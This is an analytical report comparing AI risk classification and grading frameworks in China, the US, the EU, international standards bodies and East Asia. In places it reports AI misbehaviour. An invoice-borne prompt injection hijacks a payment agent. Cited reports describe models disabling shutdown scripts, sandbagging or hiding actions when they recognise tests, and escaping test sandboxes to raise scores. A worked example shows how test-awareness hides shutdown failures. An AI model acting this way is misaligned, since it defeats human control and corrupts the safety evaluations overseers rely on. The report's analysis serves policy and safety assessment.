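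These risks can combine. Suppose an office agent has permission to read email and make payments, and an attacker sends it an invoice with hidden instructions. The instructions change the agent's goal, its permissions let it pay the attacker, and its memory may store the attacker's account as a trusted supplier.

Version 3.0 also describes models that evade human control or deceive the people testing them. TC260 cites industry reports of models that changed or disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, and of models that recognised a test and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. In other cases, models broke out of an isolated test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 doesn't name the models or the companies. It concludes that such behaviour threatens people's ability to control and interrupt AI, and makes safety tests less reliable.

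Cyberattacks are a separate category. AI lets people with little technical skill launch complex attacks by describing them in ordinary language, while defences built on fixed rules and known samples may stop working. TC260 also warns of agents that devise an attack on their own to help finish a legitimate task. A safeguard that screens only for harmful requests would miss such an attack, because there is no malicious user.

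### Data risks

The data risks in version 3.0 connect the framework to the rules on filtering and labelling. TC260 lists seven:

- false, biased or otherwise unsuitable training content
- data of unclear origin
- poor labelling
- poisoned data
- improper handling of data, including personal information
- inaccurate statements about individuals
- defective synthetic data, meaning training data that a model or other software has generated

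Poor labelling can result from incomplete rules, underqualified annotators or simple mistakes. TC260 warns that poor labelling can amplify bias and make a model worse at handling new situations. The Labelling Specification has rules on all three causes, so the detailed standard matches the broad framework well on this risk.

They fit less well on poisoning, which the framework describes as extending beyond training to the documents, web pages and stored memories that a model consults after release. An attacker who edits a company's internal knowledge base can change the answers of a model whose training data passed every check. Preventing this requires access controls and monitoring while the service is running.

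Synthetic data can also make a model lose rare information. If one text in 1,000 mentions an unusual side effect of a drug, a random sample of 1,000 texts has a 37% chance of omitting it. A model trained only on that sample could not learn about the side effect, and later models trained on its output would not recover it. TC260 warns that models can lose rare information and accumulate errors when developers repeatedly mix unscreened synthetic text into training data. It also notes that an attacker may be able to reconstruct sensitive original data from synthetic data.

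The framework's idea of safety extends well beyond defects in AI. Its inherent risks include interruptions to the supply of chips and software, which TC260 blames on export controls by countries it does not name. The framework therefore puts foreign trade restrictions in the same broad class as hallucinations, although developers can do much more about hallucinations.

### From classes to grades

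A list of risks does not show which ones deserve the most attention. Version 3.0 therefore calls for grading them by three main factors: the scenario in which people use the AI, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. A higher grade should lead to stronger safety measures.

Each of the three factors affects the likelihood or severity of harm, though none is itself a probability. A mistake matters more in surgery than in a video game, a system that plans and acts by itself has more ways to cause damage, and a fault in a widely used product can hurt more people. The method is practical because an assessor can observe all three factors without predicting an accident. However, it can underrate the danger of a small and apparently modest system, such as one that gives a single skilled attacker access to a power grid.

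TC260 sets out a separate risk management framework for agents in the longest of the document's three appendices. There is a strong case for treating agents separately, because an operator can change an agent's risk without changing its model. An agent that can only draft a payment poses less risk than one that can send it, and an agent with no lasting memory cannot carry a planted instruction into its next task. The framework's general principles call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control.

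The principles also call for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try new products under supervision and correct mistakes before a wider release. These trials could help with grading risks, since they may show how often an agent exceeds its permissions, but they are much less informative about a disaster that might happen once in a thousand years.

### The July 2026 draft standard

On 15 July 2026, TC260's secretariat published a draft national standard on classifying and grading AI applications. It is for developers and operators to use on their own products. China Briefing describes a process with two main steps.

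The first step is to classify the application by its scenario, task and capability. The scenario might be finance, healthcare or education, and the task might be generating content, supporting a decision or controlling something autonomously. Capability covers how much the system can do and how independently. The Governance Framework's third factor is scale, whereas the draft uses the task. An operator would presumably consider the number of users when estimating severity.

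The second step is to combine the probability of each risk with its impact and assign one of five grades: low, general, relatively serious, major or extraordinarily major. An appendix lists risks in five areas: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative effects, and ethics. An application's overall grade is the highest grade given to any of its risks.

This rule avoids the main flaw of the pooled pass rate in the Basic Requirements, where a model can fail every privacy question and still pass. Here, good results in four areas cannot cancel out a major risk in the fifth. But the rule makes grades sensitive to single mistakes. If an application's true grade is "general" in all five areas, and the assessor has an independent 10% chance of overrating each one, the overall grade will be too high 41% of the time. The rule also gives the same grade to an application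 with one major risk and an application with five.

Digital Policy Alert and China Briefing both give the deadline for comments as 13 September 2027, and China Briefing takes the 14-month comment period as a sign that TC260 expects a lot of industry input. The year is probably an error, because a deadline of 13 September 2026 would have given the public exactly 60 days, the same as for the draft of the Basic Requirements in 2024. If the deadline was in 2026, the consultation has already closed.

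### Two illustrative gradings

The following matrix and both applications are invented to show how such a method works. TC260 could draw the boundaries elsewhere.

| Chance of the event per year | Annoyance or small loss | A few people injured | Many people injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10% | General | Major | Extraordinarily major |
| 0.1% to 10% | Low | Relatively serious | Major |
| Below 0.1% | Low | General | Relatively serious |

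One application is a bookshop's chatbot that recommends novels from a fixed catalogue and cannot access customers' accounts. The other is an agent that controls the chlorine dose in a city's drinking water without an employee approving each change.

| Area | Bookshop chatbot | Water-treatment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber systems | Low: an attacker makes it unavailable for an hour | Relatively serious: an attacker takes it over and a few people fall ill |
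| Information | General: it will almost certainly misdescribe some books | General: it will almost certainly make minor errors in its reports |
| Physical world | Low: it controls no equipment | Major: a wrong dose could make thousands of people ill |
| Cognition and derivative effects | Low: it may steer some readers towards the same few books | General: staff could lose the skill to run the plant, with a very small chance of injuries |
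| Ethics | Low: it may occasionally make a stereotyped recommendation | General: there is a very small chance that it neglects one district and people there fall ill |
| Overall | General | Major |

The physical risk alone determines the water agent's overall grade. The company could install a pump that cannot deliver a dangerous dose, whatever the agent orders. If this reduced the annual chance of mass illness from 0.2% to 0.05%, the physical risk would fall to "relatively serious", and so would the overall grade. Lowering the overall grade further would also require better protection against attackers, because the risk from them is already graded "relatively serious".

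China Briefing advises companies to design products around a target grade early, since changing a finished product costs more. A grading standard is most useful if it leads companies to make their products safer at this stage. But companies also choose the estimates, so a company could leave the pump unchanged, report 0.05% instead of 0.2%, and get the same grade as if it had reduced the danger. An outside reviewer would need the reasoning and data behind the figure to notice.

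### Duties for each grade

The draft provides a common way to sort applications by grade, but a grade has little effect unless it determines what a company must do. Regulators could later attach requirements to the grades. China Briefing suggests that applications with high grades may eventually need stricter assessments, additional filings or licences. It also expects state-owned companies to write the standard into their purchasing conditions before any law requires it.

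TC260's other guidance could supply some of these duties. A practice guide from January 2026 gives general security principles for AI applications, and TC260-005, from May, covers ethics. Both came out before the draft, so their advice isn't tied to its five grades. In July 2026, TC260 invited organisations to help write more specific documents for finance, healthcare and broadcasting. Those documents would be a sensible place to set duties, because "human review" means something different for a loan application, an X-ray and a news programme.

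A further practice guide, from September 2025, provides a framework for classifying, grading and responding to AI security incidents, according to AI Safety in China. Grading an incident is easier than grading a future risk, because the event has already happened and only its severity needs estimating. If companies reported incidents to a common database, TC260 could use the records to improve its probability estimates. The records would help most with common failures, such as leaked personal data, and least with disasters that have never occurred.

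The draft also expects operators to reassess applications over time, so a new tool or a larger group of users could raise an application's grade. This improves on a single test before launch, but it will work only if the final text specifies which changes trigger a new assessment, since the Basic Requirements already leaves "important" updates undefined.

### The missing probabilities

The method's main weakness is that nobody has good probabilities for rare, severe events. The water company in the example needs to know whether the chance of a mass poisoning is above or below 0.1% a year. If no such accident occurs in *n* years, the company can be 95% confident only that the annual probability is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 years without an accident, or 30 years at 100 similar plants, and the company would have replaced the agent many times by then.

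Engineers in older industries estimate how likely an accident is by breaking it into steps. For example, they estimate how often a valve sticks, how often an alarm fails and how often an operator misses the warning, then multiply the probabilities if the failures are independent. If each happens one time in 100, all three happen together one time in a million. The same calculation can be badly wrong for an AI agent, because a single error could lead it to open the valve, silence the alarm and reassure the operator. With this common cause, the probability of all three failures together could be close to one in 100.

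Deliberate attacks are also hard to predict. Attackers look for weak points and share what works, so a method that fails for years can become common within a week. The frequency of past attacks on a model is therefore a poor guide to future attacks.

The evasive behaviour that TC260 describes in version 3.0 could also make a system look safer than it is in the tests that assessors rely on. Suppose an agent ignores 2% of shutdown commands in ordinary use, but recognises 90% of tests and always obeys in those. Testers will measure a failure rate of 2% × (1 − 0.9), or 0.2%, and may put the risk in a lower band.

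These problems affect policy as well as individual products. AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it considered the near-term likelihood low. The likelihood may be low for the next year or two, but "low" is too vague to justify the ranking. An event that would harm 100,000 times as many people as another has a higher expected harm unless it is at least 100,000 times less likely. Preparation may also take years, so waiting until the probability is clearly high could leave too little time.

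If severity alone decided the grade, almost any capable system could receive the highest one, because someone can usually imagine a way for it to cause disaster. Regulators could not then use the grades to set priorities, and companies might treat the grades as a formality.

Grading what testers can observe can reduce the dependence on probabilities. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究* that existing schemes for grading language-model risks are fragmented. They use AI and human experts together to break real incidents down into standard "risk cards", and grade the risks as high, medium or low with an adapted version of DREAD. This method from software security considers how much damage an attack would do, how reliably it works, how easy it is to carry out, how many people it affects and how easily attackers could discover the weakness. Testers can measure several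 of these directly, for example by counting how often a jailbreak works. The approach suits misuse better than loss of control, where there may be no attacker and no past incident to analyse.

A regulator could also set capability thresholds, requiring certain safeguards once a model can complete a specified cyberattack or disable its own monitoring in a test. The regulator would not need to estimate how often this would happen in real life, but a model that hides its ability in the test could still be graded too low. Better methods need more research, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both risk prediction and the assessment of loss-of-control risk on its research agenda.

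### Frontier risks without required tests

Chinese documents now describe frontier risks in considerable detail. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic researchers have warned about. But a provider can meet the numerical thresholds in the Basic Requirements without testing whether its model obeys a shutdown command, hides its abilities or attacks other systems. The 2025 incident guide doesn't explicitly address frontier risks either.

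Officials acknowledge part of this gap. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC data and technology centre that helped to draft version 3.0, told state television that China urgently needs regular professional tests for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of models' safeguards. The Basic Requirements has rules related to the first two, so Wang seems to think the existing checks are not enough. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, another of the drafting organisations, described a system in which companies assess themselves, outside bodies verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks.

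Wen expects the framework to have some influence even though it is not binding, because regulators can use it as a yardstick and companies that follow it can gain their customers' trust. This is plausible for measures a regulator can see, such as limits on an agent's permissions, but less plausible for a model's tendency to evade shutdown, which takes a specially designed test to detect.

Such tests could come from new standards for agents. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* summarises a 2026 report that proposes eight standards, six of them priorities for the next one to two years. They cover agent testing, communication and cooperation between agents, and the classification of agent applications. According to the newsletter, a general framework standard will probably come first, so detailed tests may take longer.

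The delay may also reflect uncertainty within the government. An analyst interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said AI safety had risen much higher on the official agenda, but the authorities had not made up their minds about it. Officials can easily add a risk to a non-binding framework and study it further. If they required a test, they would have to decide what counts as failure and whether to keep a leading Chinese company's model off the market.

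At least some of these tests would be feasible. A tester could give an agent a long task, order it to stop partway through and check whether every process it had started ended. If the agent obeyed in all 300 of 300 varied trials, the tester could be 95% confident that its failure rate under those conditions was below about 1%. The trials would have to resemble ordinary work closely enough that the agent didn't recognise them as tests. Even then, a 1% failure rate would be far too high for an agent that controls a city's water supply.

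## Risk lists and risk assessment outside China

Rules and guides outside China cover many of the same harms as the Basic Requirements, but almost none set a minimum score for models. China's list classifies risks by content, while the European Union's AI Act mainly classifies them by use, and the EU's code for the most capable models is based on what a model can do. The American framework and the main international standards cover how an organisation finds and handles risks, whatever its product.

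### The NIST framework

The main American document, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), is voluntary. According to NIST's overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, it is meant to help organisations consider trustworthiness when they design, develop, use and evaluate AI. The framework divides this work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

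Suppose a company wants to use software that ranks job applicants. Under "govern", the company decides who is responsible for the software and who can stop its use. Under "map", it describes the jobs, the applicants and the harm they could suffer, for example if the software learned from past hiring that favoured younger people. Under "measure", it compares how often older and younger applicants reach the shortlist. Under "manage", it decides whether to fix the software, limit its use or drop it.

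The functions are divided into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, but none specifies how large a gap between age groups is too large. NIST leaves that decision to the organisation and any laws that apply to it, so two companies can follow all four functions, find the same gap and reach opposite conclusions.

NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024, with about 200 suggested actions. The table describes the profile's 12 risks and matches them to China's 31. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, an unofficial summary, also lists the 12 risks.

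| NIST's risk | What it covers | Closest of China's 31 risks |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN information | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | None by name |
| Confabulation | False statements that a model presents as fact | Gross inaccuracy |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats, advice on self-harm | Terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, harm to health |
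| Data privacy | Leaking or inferring personal information | Privacy, personal information |
| Environmental impacts | Energy and other resources that AI consumes | None |
| Harmful bias and homogenisation | Unfair treatment of groups; answers that become too alike | The nine kinds of discrimination |
| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance, emotional attachment, mistaking software for a person | None |
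| Information integrity | Misleading content on a large scale | False and harmful information |
| Information security | Help with cyberattacks; attacks on the AI system itself | None by name |
| Intellectual property | Copying protected works, revealing trade secrets | Intellectual property, trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Includes sexual images of children and of people who did not consent | Obscenity and pornography |
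| Value chain and component integration | Faults in data, models or software from other suppliers | None |

NIST is revising version 1.0 of the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The profile's entries on information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts cover related subjects, so a later edition might drop or narrow them. Politics therefore shapes risk lists in the United States as well as in China, but the consequences for American companies are smaller because they can keep testing for misinformation whatever the framework contains.

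A voluntary framework can still influence how regulators supervise companies. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal regulator of national banks, has given its examiners a framework for assessing banks' use of AI in areas such as credit decisions, payments and fraud detection (OCC, 2026). The framework includes illustrative risk tiers, so a bank may have to explain to an examiner how it graded a system's risk, even though no general American law requires such grading.

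### American guidance on highly capable models

Since 2025, the US government has concentrated on security. By October 2026, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Many federal documents now use "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "AI", and the OCC uses the term even for ordinary banking software, so it doesn't imply that a system is smarter than people.

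NIST's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)* describes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluations that focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. This is a much narrower set than the 12 risks in the generative AI profile. CAISI is also supposed to guard against foreign regulation that burdens American companies, which gives it a reason to prefer voluntary standards.

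Testing for such risks often means measuring uplift, the extra ability that a person gains from using AI. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is draft guidance on how to do this, open for comment until 22 February 2027. In a simple trial, one group attempts a task with a model's help and another without. The uplift is *p*₁ − *p*₀, where *p*₁ is the success rate with the model and *p*₀ the rate without it.

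These trials need many participants. If 30 of 100 people succeed with the model and 20 of 100 succeed without it, the measured uplift is 10 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 22, so the model might be useless to an attacker or might double their chances. Narrowing the interval to five points either way would take about 570 people in each group, which is expensive when each person has to spend days in a laboratory.

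NIST has also published a report, AI 800-3, which argues that evaluators should state which statistical model they use to analyse results. This would help with the Chinese test too. A pass rate of 92% on 1,000 questions could describe only those questions, or it could estimate the pass rate on all the questions users might ask, which would have a wider margin of error.

Other American guidance deals with agents that get out of control. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, stopping, recovering from and reporting incidents. (The NSA is the National Security Agency, and CISA is the federal cybersecurity agency.) The guidance advises companies to give agents access only to what they need, restrict their network connections, and build ways to shut them down quickly.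 It also advises companies to assume that agents will often find and exploit security weaknesses.

The guidance defines a control incident as an agent taking significant actions, without instruction, that compromise its operator's rules or oversight. If an agent pays a supplier without authority because it misjudged its task, that could be a control incident. If it does so because an attacker hid instructions in an invoice, the guidance treats the payment as an instructed action. This distinction helps researchers study agents' own behaviour, but a company that logged only control incidents would miss hijackings. The agencies expect companies to set up their own severity scores, and they list common scores as future work.

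The US government also tests models directly, though companies can decline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed a testing framework weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems. A week earlier, NIST had introduced a platform for grading models in selected areas. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the platform uses exclusive data. In the Chinese test, providers write their own questions.

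A further draft, NIST (2026), classifies attacks on AI agents by the stage of a system's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. The classification does not rank attacks by severity, so it will mainly help security teams describe an attack in the same terms. The comment period ends on 18 December 2026.

### The EU AI Act's tiers

The EU's AI Act is binding and classifies AI systems mainly by what people use them for. It bans some practices and puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems. Some other systems are subject only to transparency rules, such as a requirement to tell users that they are talking to a machine. Most systems have no specific duties under this classification.

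Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can be high-risk for either of two reasons. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do. Or it may have a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Annex III covers a language model used to rank job applicants, but not the same model used to write dialogue for a video game.

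Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must run a risk management process throughout the system's life:

1. Identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.
2. Estimate these risks for both the intended use and foreseeable misuse.
3. Add any risks that appear in data collected after the product goes on sale.
4. Reduce the risks, first through design and then through controls, information and training for users.
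5. Judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The provider must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined beforehand. The maker of the hiring software, for example, might decide that older applicants' chance of reaching the shortlist must be at least 90% of younger applicants' chance. The Act sets no figure, but it requires the threshold to suit the system's purpose, so an authority could object to a threshold of 50%.

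For most uses in Annex III, the provider assesses its own system. Outside bodies have a larger role for regulated products and some biometric systems. A provider can conclude that its system is exempt, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The law firm Cooley notes that such a provider must still register the system in an EU database, because lawmakers rejected a proposal to drop that duty.

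One new rule comes closer to China's approach of listing forbidden content. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images of identifiable people. The ban also applies to a general-purpose system if such output is foreseeable and easy to reproduce and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The rule sets no maximum acceptable failure rate, so a court might have to decide whether a filter that stops 99% of attempts is reliable enough.

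### Systemic risks in the Code of Practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which developers can adapt to many uses. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of models above this threshold must assess and reduce the risk, but exceeding it does not mean that a model has failed an assessment.

Developers can meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, or they can show compliance in another way. The Code's safety chapter names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control, large cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights.

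artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) sets out the steps. The developer writes scenarios for each risk and tests the model, for example through attacks on its safeguards or studies of whether it helps people with dangerous tasks. It then estimates the likelihood and severity of harm. The estimate can be a probability, a score or a grade from a risk matrix. Unlike the developers covered by China's question banks, signatories must also use open-ended tests that look for abilities nobody expected.

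Before testing, the developer has to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that none of its models has reached, and forecast when a model might reach the next tier. The developer may proceed only if the risk is acceptable with a safety margin added. The margin allows for tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability and for safeguards that an attacker might get around.

Suppose a developer decides that an uplift of 20 percentage points in a laboratory task is unacceptable, and a trial measures 14. The model passes with a margin of five points but fails with a margin of eight. If the trial had 100 people in each group, chance could move the result by about 12 points either way, so even the larger margin would be too small. The Code requires developers to justify their criteria, but it does not set the tier or the margin.

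The Code provides more outside scrutiny than a purely internal process. Developers must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework within five business days of finalising it, and submit a report on each model before release. They must also normally give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models, including versions with few safeguards, and let them publish within 30 business days.

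### European standards and the delayed deadlines

Harmonised standards could have supplied the numbers that the AI Act leaves open, but the drafters were late. Industry and several governments warned that companies would have to comply before they had standards to follow. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the compliance dates were postponed partly so that standards could be ready first. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets the new dates.

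| Duties | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| AI Office's enforcement powers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

Article 9 therefore does not yet bind anyone, while the rules for the largest models are already enforceable.

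According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a harmonised standard provides a presumption of conformity only once the Commission has reviewed it and cited it in the EU's Official Journal. By December 2026, one standard written for the Act had reached that point. EN 18286, on quality management systems, became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. It helps a provider show that it has proper procedures for design, testing and handling problems, not that a particular product is safe.

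The risk management standard, prEN 18228, is more relevant to Article 9 but is still a draft. StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management* describes a process for identifying hazards, estimating and controlling risks, and checking whether the controls work. The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to *AI Risk Management*, the project page of the German standards institute DIN. German experts could comment until 11 November 2026, according to the same page. Unless the drafters add such levels, the finished European standard will have no equivalent of China's 90% threshold.

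Another draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, covers the logs that AI systems keep. It is scheduled for publication on 30 May 2027, about six months before the duties for Annex III systems begin. The Commission still has to review the text after that, so another delay could leave companies with very little time to adapt.

CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, have adopted an exceptional fast track. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft can skip the final vote if the public consultation is positive. The drafters then deal with any comments in the next edition. This saves months, but a first edition could be published with faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

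### ISO/IEC standards and the China-led proposal

International standards mostly cover organisations and processes. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, sets requirements for an AI management system. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), such standards require organisations to assign roles, establish risk processes and keep improving them. Outside auditors can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, but the certificate covers how the company manages its work and does not rate the safety of its models.

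ISO/IEC 23894, which European bodies adopted unchanged as CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024), gives guidance on managing AI risks. It treats risk in relation to an organisation's own objectives, whereas the European draft prEN 18228 covers risks to people and explicitly excludes risks to organisations. The two can lead to different decisions, because a leak of 50 patients' records may cost a large technology company very little but ruin some of those patients' lives.

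ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect individuals and societies, including some of what a company might miss by looking only at its own objectives. It too sets no passing score.

On 24 November 2026, Chinese officials announced a guideline on generative AI risks that China had developed with several other countries. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) calls it the world's first international standards proposal on governing generative AI. China's standards administration had proposed the project in a form dated April 2024 and named an Alibaba employee as project leader. The ballot on the proposal opened that October. In July 2025, China's national AI standards committee was discussing the text, according to SESEC's *SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting* (2025).

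The document, ISO/IEC TS 25568, is a technical specification, which ranks below a full international standard. ISO lists it as a committee draft, a stage it reached in May 2026 according to Serbia's standards institute. It was originally due to reach that stage in August 2025 and to be published in January 2027. If the delay of almost nine months persists, publication will slip to about October 2027.

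The 2024 outline of the document has eight objectives:

- keeping humans in control
- preventing catastrophic harm from generated knowledge
- preventing manipulation and incitement
- accuracy
- privacy and copyright
- transparency and accountability
- fairness
- security

It traces risks to stages in a system's life, from poor data annotation to malicious use, and has headings for the consequences and likelihood of each risk. It identifies training on human feedback as a new source of risk, because a model could learn to behave well only while people are watching. The outline contains no numerical threshold.

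According to China's proposal, existing ISO standards don't make clear who should deal with each risk. In the outline's example, a model's developer may be unable to see or block malicious users, while the company running the service can close their accounts. This could be the most useful part of the document, because companies can easily ignore a risk they share with others.

The outline's "accuracy" objective will probably be controversial because it calls for content to be true and also to "align with mainstream social values". The two can conflict, and mainstream values differ between countries. Later drafts may have changed this wording. Many national bodies have to approve the text, and they are more likely to do so if it leaves such judgements to users.

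### South Korea, Japan and Singapore

South Korea's AI Basic Act, a binding law, has been in force since January 2026. It defines "high-impact" AI by use, listing ten areas, including energy, drinking water, healthcare, hiring and lending, plus a catch-all category. Operators must check whether their system is high-impact. If it is, they must have a risk management plan, provide human supervision, give users explanations and keep records. Developers of models that are trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations and meet further criteria must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and report the results to the science ministry. As in the EU, the computing threshold determines who has duties, and there is no pass rate. The maximum fine is only 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

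Japan relies on guidance. Its AI Promotion Act of 2025 contains no penalties for companies, though the government can investigate harmful uses and give advice. The AI Guidelines for Business, from the economy and communications ministries, set out ten principles, including safety, fairness, privacy and transparency, and recommend measures in proportion to risk. The Japan AI Safety Institute's evaluation guide lists ten aspects to check, including toxic output, misinformation, robustness and data quality. Companies decide which aspects matter for their product and what result is good enough, although other laws, such as those on medical devices, still apply.

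Singapore also uses voluntary frameworks, but concentrates more on testing. Its 2024 framework for generative AI covers nine areas, including data, incident reporting and independent testing. A framework from January 2026 advises companies to limit what AI agents can do and to keep people accountable for them. A testing kit for AI applications covers problems such as invented facts, undesirable content, data leaks and hostile prompts. In April 2026, Singapore proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) calls it the first of its kind. According to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark*, it would standardise the methods for benchmarks and for red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. Common methods would make scores easier to compare,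 even if countries disagreed about what score is acceptable.

### The frameworks compared

| Framework | What it classifies | Categories | Pass mark | Who assesses | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Requirements (China) | Content | 31 risks | At least 90% of answers pass | Provider or outside body; regulators also test | Recommended; regulators use it in registration |
| NIST framework and generative AI profile | An organisation's risk work; types of harm | 4 functions; 12 risks | None | The organisation | Voluntary |
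| EU AI Act | Use | 4 tiers; 8 areas in Annex III, plus regulated products | Provider sets its own | Provider; outside bodies for some systems | Binding; high-risk duties start in December 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | Model capability and behaviour | 4 named systemic risks | Developer sets its own | Developer, with outside evaluators | Voluntary way to meet binding duties |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisation | No fixed list of harms | None | The organisation; optional certification | Voluntary |
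| ISO/IEC 23894 and 42005 | An organisation's risks; effects on people | No fixed list of harms | None | The organisation | Guidance |
| ISO/IEC TS 25568 | Generative AI system | 8 objectives | None in the 2024 outline | The organisation | Draft guidance |
| AI Basic Act (South Korea) | Use; computing power for training | 10 named areas and a catch-all | None | Operator or developer | Binding; initial grace period for fines |
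| AI Guidelines for Business (Japan) | An organisation's conduct | 10 principles | None | The organisation | Guidance |
| Generative AI framework (Singapore) | An organisation's practices | 9 areas | None | The organisation or an outside tester | Voluntary |

China's draft five-level grading would classify applications by scenario, task and capability, which is closer to the EU's approach than to the Basic Requirements.

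### One dangerous answer under three schemes

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and asks what to take for back pain. The chatbot recommends a high dose of ibuprofen, which can cause serious bleeding when taken with warfarin.

A Chinese assessor could count the answer as endangering physical health, one of the 31 risks. If the service gives medical information, the answer would also count as grossly inaccurate. Either way, it is one failure among 1,000 answers, and the model can pass with up to 100 failures. The provider also doesn't have to include a question about drug interactions. The Chinese scheme classifies the answer as bad but doesn't take into account that it could kill someone.

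Under the NIST framework, the answer is mainly a confabulation, but it also involves human-AI configuration because the user may trust the chatbot too much. A careful company would map the risk by considering which patients might ask such questions, then have pharmacists rate a sample of answers. It might then make the chatbot refer questions about certain drugs to a doctor. The framework is voluntary, so a company could skip all these steps.

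In the EU, a chatbot's legal classification depends on what its provider says it is for. A general-purpose chatbot is normally not high-risk under the AI Act, even if thousands of people ask it about their medicines. Software sold to recommend treatments is usually a medical device, and the law on medical devices already applies to it. If that law requires an outside assessment, the software is also high-risk under the AI Act, and its maker will have to test for drug interactions under Article 9 from August 2028.

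The two products could use the same model and give the same answer. Classifying by use sensibly puts the strictest checks on companies that invite patients to rely on their products, but it also gives providers a reason to write "not for medical use" in the instructions and leave the chatbot unchanged. The Code of Practice provides little help here because one wrong answer is not a systemic risk, though a developer would have to consider such errors if they could affect public health on a large scale.

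### Which risks the lists share

AIR 2024 identified 314 distinct risk categories in eight government policies from China, the EU and the United States and in the policies of 16 companies. It is now mainly of historical interest, because the Basic Requirements has since replaced TC260-003 and the paper predates the EU's Code of Practice.

Newer comparisons still find risks that the lists share. *Seeking Human Security Consensus* treats bias, copyright and data leakage as universal concerns, and all three appear by name or in substance in both China's list and NIST's. Seven of NIST's 12 risks have a close Chinese counterpart. The five without one are weapons, cybersecurity, human-AI configuration, environmental impacts and the supply chain. China's list also includes subversion, separatism and harm to the national image, which NIST's does not.

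The risks in China's list and the EU Code barely overlap. None of the Code's four named risks appears by name among China's 31, although some harmful manipulation would fall under entries on false information or mental health. Each list suits its purpose. The Basic Requirements applies to any public chatbot, while the Code applies to a small number of developers whose models could cause large-scale damage. However, China has no equivalent of the Code that requires tests of its most capable models.

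The China-led ISO outline covers all four. It mentions weapons, hacking, manipulation and models that escape human control, as well as privacy, copyright and fairness. Some of its wording closely resembles that of NIST's profile, including a reference to "obscene, degrading, and/or abusive content". The Chinese experts who work on international standards evidently think a standard can cover these risks.

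Countries can also appear to agree more than they do when their risk lists use the same category names. China and the United States both list false information as a risk, but they may disagree about which account of a protest is false. A shared category is more meaningful when it covers harms that testers everywhere would recognise, such as a leaked identity number or working instructions for a nerve agent. International testing standards are most likely to succeed for those harms.

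### Fixed thresholds and required processes

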